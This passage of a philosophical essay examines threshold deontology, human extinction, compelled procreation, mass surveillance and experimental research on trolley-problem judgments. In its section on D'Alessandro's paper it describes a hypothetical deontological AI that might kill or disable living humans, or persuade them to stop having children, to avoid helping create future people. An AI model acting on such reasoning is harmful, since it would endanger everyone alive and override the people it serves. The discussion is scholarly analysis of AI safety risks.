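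Kinsella replies that the purpose of rights is to let people use scarce resources without constant conflict, and that it would be bizarre to derive from them a duty to keep the species going. He accepts that an ethic can't be right if following it would exterminate everyone. Hans-Hermann Hoppe, whom he quotes, rejects universal co-ownership of bodies on this ground, because people who needed everyone's permission to act would quickly starve. Libertarian rights allow the tenth person to wake the others, so the view is consistent, but it doesn't settle whether he ought to wake them. Under Thomson's distinction, leaving them to die would be indecent even if it violated no one's rights.

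A person can deny a duty to reproduce without contradicting himself. The reader proposed otherwise, because this person wouldn't exist if his parents hadn't reproduced. But he can be glad that they had him without thinking they were obliged to, just as a woman whose grandparents met because of a war can condemn the war.

### Compelled procreation

Kinsella also imagines a hundred people who decide to have no children, perhaps because an incurable disease would soon kill the parents and leave their babies to die. Such a disease makes the question too easy. In a harder version, everyone is healthy and any children would have good lives, but nobody wants them. Humanity will end when the youngest person dies. A government could prevent this by forcing some women to have children.

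The government wouldn't need to kill anyone to force the pregnancies. But nobody now alive would die sooner if it did nothing, whereas a billion existing people would die if Alice had her abortion. A threshold deontologist has to decide how much harm the forced pregnancies would prevent, which depends on whether extinction is bad apart from its effects on existing people.

Kellis and Torres (2025), in *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?*, separate the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. They illustrate the difference with two worlds, one containing 11 billion people and the other 10 billion. In each world, the same catastrophe kills 10 billion people, so a billion survive in the first and nobody survives in the second. On what Kellis and Torres call equivalence views, the two catastrophes are equally bad, because the same number of people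 die and nobody is left to suffer from humanity's absence. On further-loss views, the second is much worse because it also prevents all the good that later generations would have enjoyed or achieved. (There are also people who think that extinction would be an improvement.)

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defends a version of the equivalence view in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She relies on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, under which an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can reject a principle only because of what it would do to someone, and a person who will never exist has no complaint about not existing. The loss of science, art and rational life doesn't give anyone a complaint either. So causing extinction would be wrong only because existing people would suffer, die early or be distressed. If everyone freely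 chose to have no children, there would be no obvious objection.

The last people would still have some complaints. They would grow old with nobody younger to nurse them or grow their food. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has also argued that much of what we do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would seem pointless if we knew that no one would come after us. A contractualist can count these as reasons for people to have children. But a woman whom the government proposed to force into pregnancy would have a much stronger complaint, especially if machines could look after the old.

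On a further-loss view, the stakes are enormous. Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Total utilitarians hold that we should maximize the sum of well-being, and far more people could live in the future than are alive today. Kellis and Torres worry that health professionals who accepted such a view might restrict contraception if a falling population seemed to threaten the species. They doubt that being extinct would be bad. They think a long future for humanity would be good if people's lives were worthwhile, but that we should not do whatever it takes to secure one.

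A threshold deontologist would take a risk by counting future people in the same way as living people. Suppose that a hundred trillion more people will live if humanity survives. A measure that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then save 100,000 future lives on average. If the threshold for killing were 1,000 lives, a government would be allowed to kill an innocent person for this tiny reduction. Deontologists introduced thresholds for rare disasters, but these thresholds would override constraints all the time.

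She could avoid this by counting only what people stand to lose, as Brennan did in *Thresholds for Rights*. People who are never conceived lose nothing, so their absence wouldn't count toward the threshold. She can still think that extinction matters, hope that people choose to have children, and think that the government should pay for childcare and fertility treatment, while denying that an empty future could justify forced pregnancy. A critic will ask why something so bad should have no weight against a constraint. She could answer that it has some weight, but then she would need to say how much, and the number of people who would never exist might again be large enough to outweigh the constraint.

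Forced pregnancy might also have to continue for generations. If the children grew up not wanting children either, the government would have to force some of them to reproduce, and then some of their children. That would be harder to justify than coercing a single generation to save humanity. But one generation might be enough if the children wanted families of their own.

### Whether there is a right over procreation itself

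It is unclear which right the government would violate. Earl (2021), in *Against Procreative Moral Rights*, argues that there is no distinct moral right to have or avoid having children, only an overlap of other rights, such as rights over one's own body, privacy, parenthood and pregnancy.

To separate these rights from procreation, Earl describes two women. Jada can't sustain a pregnancy and wants a surrogate to carry an embryo made from her egg. The law forbids this to save medical resources and help orphans find homes sooner, though Jada may adopt or use a surrogate who provides the egg herself. Kotone donated eggs for research, and one of them accidentally developed into an embryo. The law lets an anonymous couple use the embryo to have a child, against Kotone's wishes. She will never be pregnant or have any parental duties. Earl thinks each law interferes with a woman's choice about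 procreation, but neither violates her rights.

Kotone's case is more convincing than Jada's, because many readers will think Jada loses something too important for a government to take away for the sake of efficiency. Earl replies that visiting Machu Picchu is also very important to some people, and that a government may still restrict tourism there. But Jada wants a relationship that would shape most of her life. Earl is right that this doesn't prove she has a right to it, but it makes the comparison with tourism weak.

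Earl denies that the argument permits governments to coerce people's reproductive choices, since nearly every realistic way of doing so would violate some other right. Forced pregnancy violates a woman's right over her body whether or not she has a further right not to procreate. Earl accepts overriding rights when that is necessary to protect others from very serious harm. But people who are never conceived aren't harmed, so this exception would apply only if the last generation would suffer badly without younger people.

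The argument would make a difference if nobody had to be pregnant. Suppose the last generation had left thousands of frozen embryos, engineers had built artificial wombs, and the donors objected to the embryos being used. The government could still raise a new generation without touching anyone. On Earl's view, this would violate no right over procreation. Someone who still thought it wrong would need another reason, such as concern for children growing up in a society that didn't want them.

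### When a ban on harm favors extinction

So far, constraints have protected people from those who would coerce them to save humanity. D’Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that a deontologist's concern about harm may even count in favor of extinction. He asks whether powerful AI systems would be safe if their designers taught them deontology. His main target is the moderate view that reasons against harming people are much stronger than reasons to benefit them. The argument runs as follows:

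1. Creating a person causes someone to exist who will have both pains and pleasures.
2. Causing pains is a way of harming, and causing pleasures is a way of benefiting.
3. Harming someone is wrong unless the benefits are dramatically greater than the harms.
4. The benefits of a typical life are not dramatically greater than its harms.
5. So creating people is wrong.

The philosopher David Benatar reaches the same conclusion by arguing that most lives are very bad. D'Alessandro's version doesn't need that premise, because if harms count 1,000 times as much as benefits, even a life with fifty times as much pleasure as pain isn't good enough. Forcing people to have children would then be wrong because it would harm both the mothers and the children.

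An AI system that accepted this conclusion might simply refuse to help people reproduce. But D'Alessandro thinks it could be more dangerous if it also had a duty to minimize its own future wrongs. If it expected people to use it to settle other galaxies, and so help create at least 10²³ people, it might disable or kill the ten billion now alive to avoid taking part. Deontologists can forbid this if they hold that constraints apply only to what an agent is doing now. The system could still try to persuade people to stop having children, and D'Alessandro fears that a very persuasive one would succeed.

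The third step is the weakest. It is plausible that we may not harm one person to give someone else a slightly larger benefit, but less plausible when the same person receives both the harm and the benefit. A surgeon may cut open an unconscious patient to save the patient's leg without first showing that a leg is worth 1,000 times the pain of the operation.

A defender can reply that the surgeon prevents a greater harm, whereas parents confer a benefit on someone who didn't need it. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin imagines a rich man who drops gold bars from a plane to enrich the people below. One bar breaks a man's arm. Although the gold may be worth far more to the injured man than an unbroken arm, the rich man seems to have wronged him by imposing the injury without his consent. But the injured man already had a life for the gold to interrupt, and an uncreated child does not, so it is doubtful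 that the child needs the same protection.

D'Alessandro points out that weakening the third step creates a problem. If harms counted only twice as much as benefits, it would be permissible to create many ordinary people. But if the same ratio applied to killing, it would be permissible to kill one person to save two, which few deontologists would accept. It would be better for them to say that the strong ratio protects people from being sacrificed for others and doesn't apply to weighing a person's own pains against their own pleasures.

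Deontologists who deny that harms to different people add up face another problem. Some of them would decide whom to save by a lottery weighted by the size of each group. D'Alessandro observes that if we had to choose between human extinction and the loss of half the population, this lottery would leave a one in three chance of extinction, even though the other option would save half of humanity.

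### Restrictions placed on everyone

Alice and the women in the dying society would bear burdens that other people escape, but governments could also try to protect humanity by restricting everybody. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu worry that technology is making it easier for a few people to kill very many. In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom, and the God Machine* (2012), they describe an extreme form of restriction, in which a computer monitors everyone's thoughts, desires and intentions. It does not interfere with minor lies and other small wrongs, but if someone is about to commit murder, it alters his intention, and he thinks he has changed his mind.

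The God Machine differs from forced pregnancy because it overrides only people who are about to do something gravely wrong. Alice threatens nobody, and the government would use her body to save others. A would-be murderer has no prerogative to kill, and stopping him doesn't use him as a means. Persson and Savulescu add that someone who never intends to commit murder remains free, since the machine never changes her decisions. They think the loss of freedom for people who do intend it is worth accepting to prevent terrible harm.

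John Harris, who devised the survival lottery, had already objected to proposals of this kind. He quoted Milton's description of human beings as "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall" and argued that there is no virtue in doing what one cannot avoid. This is a reason to value moral choice, but it is hard to tell a murder victim's family that the murderer's freedom to choose was worth her life. Most people would also refrain from murder without the machine, so they would deserve as much credit with it as they do now.

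The secrecy of the intervention is more troubling. A prisoner knows that guards are restraining him and can still believe that they are wrong, but someone whose intention the machine has altered can't object, because he doesn't know anything has happened. The designers would also have to decide which acts are gravely wrong, and the disagreements about catastrophe cases show how difficult that would be. A machine built by absolutists would stop Jim from shooting one captive, so Pedro would shoot all twenty, while one built by consequentialists would let Thomson's surgeon operate. If the designers made a mistake and the machine treated attempts to correct it as a grave wrong, nobody could fix the mistake.

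In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers controlling what people do without interfering with their minds. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. Nuclear weapons require materials that are hard to obtain, and Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made them at home by passing an electric current through metal between sheets of glass.

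If one person in a million would use such a weapon to destroy a city, a world of eight billion people would have 8,000 of them. If the police stopped 99.9% of them, eight cities would still be lost. Ordinary policing could not come close to that rate, so Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software alerts officers to suspicious behavior, and they can intervene within minutes. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless we have much stronger policing or global government. He does not claim to have shown that this is true, and he does not claim that we should build the system now.

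If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, each person has a reason to accept surveillance, because it protects her as well as others. The burden is also smaller than nine months of forced pregnancy. But it would fall more heavily on dissidents and unpopular minorities, who have more to fear from a government that can watch everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could also help a tyranny last indefinitely. That would itself be a catastrophe, so the risk has to be weighed against the danger of a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

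The possible length of the restrictions also matters. Walzer's supreme emergency ended when Britain's situation improved, but nobody can uninvent one of Bostrom's "black ball" technologies. Once everyone knew how to make a bomb at home, governments could say the emergency would last as long as people remembered the method. Before any such invention, they could say the next one might be a black ball. If freedom yielded to every possible danger, the threshold would offer very little protection, so a deontologist would need to require good evidence of a particular threat. In Bostrom's example, however, that evidence might arrive only after the first city had been destroyed.

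## Whether judgments about extreme cases can be trusted

Nearly every argument so far has relied on a judgment about a case, for example that the surgeon in Transplant may not operate, or that someone should kill one person to save a million. Psychologists have put trolley cases to tens of thousands of people, whose answers vary much more than those Thomson reported.

### How widely people share the judgments

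In late 2020, the PhilPapers survey asked professional philosophers what one ought to do in Thomson's Bystander case, which psychologists call Switch, and in Footbridge. The organizers invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed the survey. The figures include people who only leaned toward an answer.

| Case | Turn the trolley or push the man | Don't | Other |
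|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 63% | 13% | 23% |
| Footbridge | 22% | 56% | 22% |

The 13% gave the answer that Thomson reached in 2008. Some of the 23% probably think that the bystander may turn the trolley but doesn't have to, since a question about what one *ought* to do has no obvious option for that view. The separate totals don't show how many philosophers gave the famous pair of answers, to turn the trolley but not push the man. Because 63% and 56% add to 119%, at least 19% must have given both. The real share is probably a good deal higher, but the pair is not a consensus. Philosophers' agreement is also weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, because most of them learned these cases from the same few papers.

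In a 2007 study by Marc Hauser and colleagues, 89% of participants thought it permissible to turn the trolley and 11% thought it permissible to push the man. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) lists this contrast among the findings that Many Labs 2, a large replication project, reproduced.

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) is the largest study. Visitors to a website about self-driving cars could also answer the classic trolley cases, in random order and in any of ten languages. For each case, they chose between two pictures to show what a man in blue should do. About 70,000 people answered all three cases. On average across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and this ranking was the same in every country.

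These were volunteers who had come across a popular website. Of the roughly 20,000 who answered questions about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college. But *Small-scale utilitarianism* also reports high acceptance of sacrifice among a horticultural population in Nicaragua.

Differences in wording do not easily explain the rise from 11% to 51% for Footbridge. Hauser asked whether pushing was permissible, while the website asked what the man should do, and the second question ought to have drawn less support for pushing. Age may explain part of the difference. Awad and colleagues cite evidence that acceptance has grown for decades and has reached 45% to 60% among people born after 1990. Whatever the cause, only about half of these respondents condemned the push, so it is inaccurate to write today that everyone does.

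Awad and colleagues think the shared ranking comes from basic cognitive processes rather than local norms. That would explain why people agree, but it wouldn't show that they are right, since people everywhere are fooled by many of the same optical illusions. They also found that people endorse sacrifice less in countries where it is hard to replace friends, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67. They suggest that people distrust someone who would kill one person to save five, and that losing others' trust does more harm where new friends are hard to find. If so, some people reject the sacrifice partly because of what others would think of them. But correlations between countries can't show why any particular person answered as she did.

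### The order in which people meet the cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested the expectation that philosophers have steadier judgments than the public. They gave pairs of cases in different orders to philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. The table shows how many in each group gave pushing the man and turning the trolley the same moral rating.

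| Group | Switch came first | Footbridge came first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD who work on ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who read Footbridge first tend to condemn the push and then the switch. People who read Switch first tend to approve of it, but many then condemn the push. Training did not change this pattern.

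At the end, the experimenters asked whether it is worse to use a death as a means of saving several people than to cause one as a side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first said yes, compared with 46% of those who had seen Footbridge first. When the experimenters also arranged a second pair of cases to push opinion in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Schwitzgebel concluded that many philosophers had chosen a principle afterward to fit judgments that the order of the cases had shaped. This would be a serious problem for reflective equilibrium, because a philosopher who adjusts her principles to her judgments would end up with different principles depending on which case she read first.

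That second result did not replicate. For a 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 59% of those who saw Switch first endorsed the principle, as did 62% of those who saw it second.

The effect on judgments about the cases did hold up. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Turning the trolley averaged 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second. The average for pushing the man moved only from 5.5 to 5.2. Order therefore mainly affects the judgment that permits a killing. People's reaction to Footbridge, which a consequentialist might dismiss as unstable, is the more stable of the two.

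Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These people took about twice as long, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the subject. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two acts equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. Among other philosophers, the share rose from 42% to 52%, but the sample of 99 specialists is too small to show that they are more easily swayed than their colleagues.

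Some philosophers defended their reliance on cases by saying that early experiments tested only laypeople. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* points out that researchers could easily test experts on the same irrelevant factors, and these two studies count heavily against the defense. They don't show that every expert is swayed by such factors, however. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that Thomson would have rated the two acts equally when they were presented in one order and unequally when they were presented in the other.

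An order effect is also a bias only if the earlier case gives no good reason to judge the later one differently. Someone who has just condemned the push may notice for the first time that turning the trolley also kills a man, a comparison that someone who rated Switch first didn't have. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, Ezio Di Nucci reports that people no longer find it permissible to turn the trolley if they have first considered Thomson's version, in which the bystander could sacrifice himself. Thomson would say that they had learned something from the first case, while a critic would say that it had biased their judgment of the second, and the experiment can't show which of them is right.

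Michael Otsuka raised the same worry about Loop. His 2008 article suggested that philosophers approve of turning the trolley in Loop because Thomson introduced it straight after the ordinary trolley case. When he taught students Footbridge first and then a looping case, most of those who raised their hands thought the killing impermissible. He also reports that people who saw a looping case first in Hauser's online test split evenly. The 42-country study is more favorable to Thomson, with 72% supporting the sacrifice, but its participants saw the three cases in random order, and many had already seen Switch.

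Hearing someone else's verdict can also change a person's own. In an experiment from May 2023, participants read advice from ChatGPT about Footbridge before judging the case. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that the advice influenced participants even when it came without an argument. Some people who change their verdict may have learned from an argument, but that cannot explain the influence of advice that gave none.

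### Unger's extra options and Norcross's complaint against Kamm

In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), Peter Unger changed people's verdicts by adding choices. A trolley is heading for six people, and you can do one of four things:

1. Do nothing, so that the six die.
2. Turn the trolley onto a side track, where it kills three people.
3. Send a second trolley into its path, killing the two passengers inside.
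4. Use a remote control to steer a large man on motorized roller skates into its path, killing him.

Norcross (2008) reports in *Off Her Trolley?* that Unger found most people think the fourth option at least permissible. When Unger removed the second and third options, most people said the fourth was wrong. Yet everyone agreed that the presence of the other two options made no moral difference.

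Norcross repeated this with several of his classes. He sent a random half of the students out of the room and gave the full case to the rest, 75% to 85% of whom said that the fourth option was permissible. He then gave the two-option version to the students he had sent out. In all but one class, 65% to 75% of them said that only doing nothing was permissible. Every student in both groups denied that the extra options mattered.

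These were informal votes in front of a teacher who is a committed consequentialist, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The inconsistency is harder to dismiss, because anyone who would give both verdicts and also thinks the extra options are irrelevant has to change her mind about something. Unger, who thought that reactions to particular cases often hide our deeper values, trusted the verdict on the longer version. But killing one person may look mild only beside killing three, just as an expensive coat looks reasonable beside one that costs twice as much. If so, the shorter version is the fairer test.

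Norcross uses these results to criticize the method Kamm describes in *Intricate Ethics* (2007). Kamm tells readers to consult their own judgments about as many cases as necessary, to assume that some principle explains them all, and not to dismiss a judgment as a mistake merely because it conflicts with a simple principle. She thinks one person who analyzes her own judgments accomplishes much more than a survey would.

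In one of Kamm's cases, a trolley is heading for five people. A bystander turns it toward three others, and can then turn it again toward one person whom no single turn at the start could have reached. Kamm says that the second turn is impermissible, but that if all three tracks had met at one junction, it would have been permissible to send the trolley straight toward the one. Norcross put the case to many people, including firm opponents of consequentialism, and none of them agreed with her. He asks what would happen if someone tied the two levers together so that one pull moved both sets of points. He compares her theory to Ptolemaic astronomy, in which astronomers kept adding circles to the planets' orbits to fit their observations.

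Kamm can reply that most people have thought about such cases for only a minute, and that nobody settles a question in geometry by a vote. But moral philosophers can't check their answers as geometers can, which weakens the reply. Readers have little reason to accept a complicated principle that depends on a judgment only one philosopher shares. They have much more reason to trust Kamm's verdict on Footbridge, which most philosophers share.

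Norcross also argues from his own invented cases. In one of Kamm's cases, a trolley and a tractor are both about to kill five people. Turning the trolley would gently push a man into the path of the tractor, which would kill him and stop. Kamm thinks this is impermissible. In Norcross's variation, the turned trolley decapitates the man, and his head rolls down a hill and stops the tractor. Norcross thinks this can't differ morally from an ordinary trolley case in which the victim's head happens to roll away, because otherwise it would be acceptable to decapitate someone only if his head did no good.

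A defender of the means principle can reply that, in the ordinary case, moving the trolley away from the five is enough to save them. When a tractor is also coming, moving the trolley saves nobody unless the man's head stops the tractor, so the only justification for killing him is that his body will stop it. This reply may not persuade readers, but Norcross also needs them to trust a judgment about a strange case. His classroom votes give them the same reason to distrust that judgment as to distrust Kamm's.

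### Raising the stakes

Most of these studies set one life against five. In a 2006 paper, the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon described an emergency in which billions of people would die unless someone threw a man in front of a train. Most participants said that throwing him would break a moral rule, but most also said that it would not be wrong, all things considered. A threshold deontologist would give both answers, but a consequentialist such as Hare could also accept both by saying that the rule is useful and this case is an exception.

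Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon (2014) compared killing one person to save five with killing one to save 500. Having to answer quickly or hold something in memory made people less likely to endorse the killing when five lives were at stake, but made little difference when 500 were. So people don't need long reflection to accept a killing when enough lives depend on it. Opponents of thresholds therefore can't easily dismiss the judgment as a rationalization, though the speed of the judgment doesn't show that it is correct.

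Judgments about large numbers of deaths also depend on how the question describes them. In the 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman used a well-known type of problem in which an unusual disease will kill 800 people unless officials act. One program will save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody, so on average it also saves

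1/4 × 800 = 200.

Some participants read instead that 600 people would die under the first program, which is equivalent. Across this problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of deaths, but only 32% did when the wording was in terms of people saved. The figures for other participants were 83% and 43%.

David Mandel has suggested that such answers may be rational, because "200 will be saved" can mean *at least* 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that readers should then have given the same answers when the problem came second, and they didn't. Their result is a problem for Cook's proposal to set moral thresholds where people's intuitions become clear. If how the deaths are described affects judgments about killing in the same way, his method could produce two thresholds for the same emergency.

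### What people do when the choice seems real

Few experimenters can ask people to kill anyone, so Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, used mice and electric shocks. About 200 people first answered ordinary trolley-style dilemmas. Later, some of them faced two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. A machine would give the five a painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the participant pressed a button to redirect the shock to the other cage, according to the British Psychological Society's *Psychology’s favourite moral thought experiment doesn’t predict real-world behaviour*. No mouse received a shock. Other participants only imagined the choice.

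Of the people who believed the shock was real, 84% pressed the button, while only 66% of those who imagined the situation said they would. Many of those who pressed it were apologetic afterward. People's answers to the earlier dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button, but partly predicted how they thought and felt about the decision. Bostyn told the Association for Psychological Science that research on imagined dilemmas is still crucial (*People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*).

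The experiment resembles Switch more than Footbridge, and a shock to a mouse is far less serious than a person's death. A participant could consistently refuse to kill one human being to save five and still redirect a shock between mice. Even if people's answers matched their conduct perfectly, that would show only that they do what they say they would do, not that they are right to do it. Similarly, if most drivers who think speeding is wrong speed anyway, we don't conclude that speeding is right.

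Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, asked whether the decision-maker's role matters in familiar situations as it does in trolley cases. When they moved the structure of the trolley problem to a more everyday setting, the effect of role reversed. This is a problem for anyone who bases a general principle on the contrast between Foot's driver and Thomson's bystander. But the result doesn't show that role is irrelevant, because judgments may have changed in response to morally relevant responsibilities that the new setting introduced.

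### The argument from unreliable emotion

Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, has proposed that people judge these cases in two ways. A slower process adds up costs and benefits, and usually favors saving more lives. A fast emotional process makes us recoil from certain kinds of violence, and usually favors the answer that a deontologist would give. Greene and Singer have each used this account to argue that the reluctance to push the man is a poor guide to what is right. Their reasoning can be put like this:

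1. People refuse to push mainly because close, physical violence sets off an automatic emotional response.
2. Whether a killing involves physical force makes no moral difference.
3. A response to something that makes no moral difference is no evidence about right and wrong.
4. The judgment that we should save more lives does not depend on such a response.
5. So we should trust that judgment and not the reluctance to push.

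Singer adds an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, people lived in small groups and could kill someone only up close, by hitting, strangling or shoving him. Natural selection could give our ancestors a horror of that kind of violence, but not of throwing a railway switch.

In a 2001 brain-scan experiment, Greene and his colleagues found that stories like Footbridge activated brain areas that they associated with emotion, while stories like Switch activated areas involved in working memory. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object that this result compared stories and not answers, so it didn't show that people who refuse to push reason differently from people who agree to. Those brain areas also have many other functions. And researchers who label every decision to act "utilitarian" assume they know why people chose it, though some people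 may have guessed, made a mistake or reasoned in some other way.

Two further findings seemed to favor Greene. First, people took longer to approve of killings like the one in Footbridge than to condemn them, as if they had to overcome a first reaction. But Selim Berker, in a 2009 reply to Greene and Singer, pointed out that stories of killing for selfish reasons, which nearly everyone condemns at once, had distorted the average. In the second, more impressive finding, six patients with damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion endorsed killings like the push more often than healthy people did. But Quinlan and Cohen describe critics who thought this undermined Greene's theory, because the damage seemed to lie near an area he had linked to utilitarian reasoning.

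The evidence that physical force affects people's judgments is much better. In 2009, Greene and colleagues found that people object more to a killing when the killer uses his own muscular force. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated the experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries. They excluded 80.6% of them from the main analysis, most often because they already knew such dilemmas. In the main trolley comparison, which included 1,569 people, muscular force lowered the killing's acceptability on a nine-point scale by 0.85 points in Eastern countries, 1.10 in Southern countries and 0.59 in Western ones. The result held when the researchers included the people who knew the dilemmas.

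Greene had also found that force matters more when the killer uses the victim's death as a means. Bago and colleagues found strong evidence of this in Western countries, but inconclusive evidence in Eastern countries. In Southern countries, the result depended on whether the analysis included people familiar with the dilemmas.

No principle in the trolley debate makes muscular force decisive, so deontologists should concede that part of our horror at the push is irrelevant. But only part of it depends on force. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, some participants judged a version in which a lever drops the man through a trapdoor. The average rating was 4.5 for the trapdoor, 5.3 for pushing him and 3.7 for turning the trolley, with higher ratings meaning worse. Half of the difference between pushing the man and turning the trolley therefore remained without the push, and a deontologist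 can attribute that half to the use of the man's body. She shouldn't make too much of this, because 4.5 is only just on the bad side of neutral.

Nichols and Mallon found a similar contrast in other experiments that involved almost no violence. In these, a child breaks one teacup to save several, although his mother has forbidden him to break any. People distinguished between diverting the danger toward a single cup and throwing a cup to stop it. Evolution is unlikely to have given us a specific aversion to throwing cups, so the distinction probably has another explanation.

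### Berker's and Kahane's replies

Berker's main objection is that the neuroscience contributes nothing to the argument, which depends entirely on its second step, the claim that physical force makes no moral difference. We believe this claim because it seems obvious when we think about cases, not because brain scans showed it. Greene and Singer want us to distrust exactly this kind of judgment.

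Greene can reply that the experiments still show something we didn't know, that force was influencing our judgments. A judge who learns that she gives longer sentences before lunch has a good reason to review them, even though no experiment showed her that hunger is irrelevant to justice. This is a fair defense of the experiments, but it supports only the modest conclusion that we should set aside the effect of physical force, and most deontologists already thought we should.

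Berker also questions the fourth step. A judgment can go wrong by ignoring something important as well as by responding to something trivial. A deontologist thinks that simply counting the dead ignores whether anyone had a right not to be killed. To show that counting is reliable, Greene and Singer would first have to show that such rights don't matter, which is the point in dispute.

Guy Kahane (2011) argues that if an evolutionary origin discredits our horror of shoving people, it should also discredit our belief that pain is bad, which helped our ancestors avoid injury. A utilitarian who can't rely on that belief has no reason to prevent anyone's pain, so the evolutionary argument threatens to undermine the theory it was meant to support. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer answered that natural selection is unlikely to have produced impartial concern for distant strangers, so this concern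 must come from reason. Kahane replied that this defends only impartiality, and that a utilitarian still needs to know what is good for people before she can promote it impartially.

Kahane has also challenged the link between emotion and deontology. Kant's householder, who won't lie to the murderer at the door, obeys a strict rule despite a strong feeling that he should protect his friend. In a 2012 brain-scanning study, Kahane and colleagues included cases like this, in which the deontological answer is less intuitive. They found that differences in brain activity had more to do with whether an answer was intuitive than with which moral theory it fitted.

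In 2015, he and other colleagues reported that people who endorse sacrificing one person for several are not especially concerned about humanity as a whole, and are no more willing to make sacrifices themselves. Paul Conway, Greene and others disputed this in 2018. They used a different statistical method and philosophers' answers to argue that such judgments do reflect concern for the greater good. The dispute matters less for ethics than for psychologists who use these dilemmas to identify utilitarians, since a selfish person can correctly judge that five deaths are worse than one.

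In a later version of his argument, Greene held, like Hare, that our emotional responses suit ordinary situations but not strange ones. He compared these responses to the automatic settings on a camera and recommended deliberate reasoning about problems that people have rarely faced. His argument applies directly to catastrophe cases, because nobody has much experience of deciding whether to kill one person to save a million.

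This is good advice against trusting a first reaction, but deliberate reasoning needs premises. One person may start from the premise that a million deaths are a million times as bad as one, and another from the premise that nobody may use a person's body without his consent. Both can reason slowly and calmly, and they will still disagree about the surgeon.

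## Whether moral principles must answer to cases that could never happen

Greene warned only against trusting a first reaction to a strange case. Some philosophers go further and hold that such cases are the wrong test of a moral principle, however carefully anyone thinks about them. In *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* (2011), Jakob Elster separates two arguments for this view. One is about what principles are for:

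1. The purpose of moral principles is to guide what people do in the actual world.
2. We should test a principle only on cases where it could serve its purpose.
3. Outlandish cases never arise in the actual world.
4. So outlandish cases can't show that a moral principle is mistaken.

The other is about the people who judge the cases:

1. We test moral principles against our judgments about cases.
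2. We developed our ability to judge by dealing with ordinary cases.
3. An ability that people develop on one kind of case is unreliable on very different kinds.
4. Outlandish cases are very different from ordinary ones.
5. So our judgments about outlandish cases are a poor test of moral principles.

If the argument from purpose is sound, outlandish cases are irrelevant even if we could judge them perfectly. The argument from competence could be sound even if moral principles apply in every possible world, because we might be unable to tell what is right in most of those worlds.

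### Principles made for this world

Suppose someone argues that eating meat is wrong because it involves killing animals, and a critic replies that factories might one day grow meat in vats. The critic may be right about the vats, but the argument was about the meat people eat now. The example comes from *intuitions and framing thought* (2005), a blog post about a talk by the philosopher Adrian Walsh. He thought bizarre cases should be judged by how an author uses them, and are not suspect in themselves.

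The claim that no killing of an innocent person could ever be right is false if even one possible killing of an innocent person would be right, just as the number 2 refutes the claim that all primes are odd. In *Thought Experiments in Ethics*, Brun (2017) distinguishes practical principles, which only have to give the right results in our world, from "deeper" principles, which are meant to capture moral truths. Unrealistic cases are relevant only to the deeper principles.

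If "Never kill the innocent" is meant as a rule of thumb, it depends on facts about people, such as the fact that people who think they have found an exception are usually mistaken, frightened or lying. A story in which one killing saves humanity and the killer can't be mistaken changes those facts, so it is no objection to the rule. Hare held the same view about everyday rules in general. Joseph Spino, in *Defusing Dangers of Imaginary Cases* (2012), similarly denies that the ticking bomb case is a counterexample to policies against torture.

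The same words can also express a basic principle, that killing an innocent person is wrong whatever else is true, rather than a prediction about how killings usually turn out. That principle is false if it would be right to kill an innocent person to save humanity, even if no such case ever happens.

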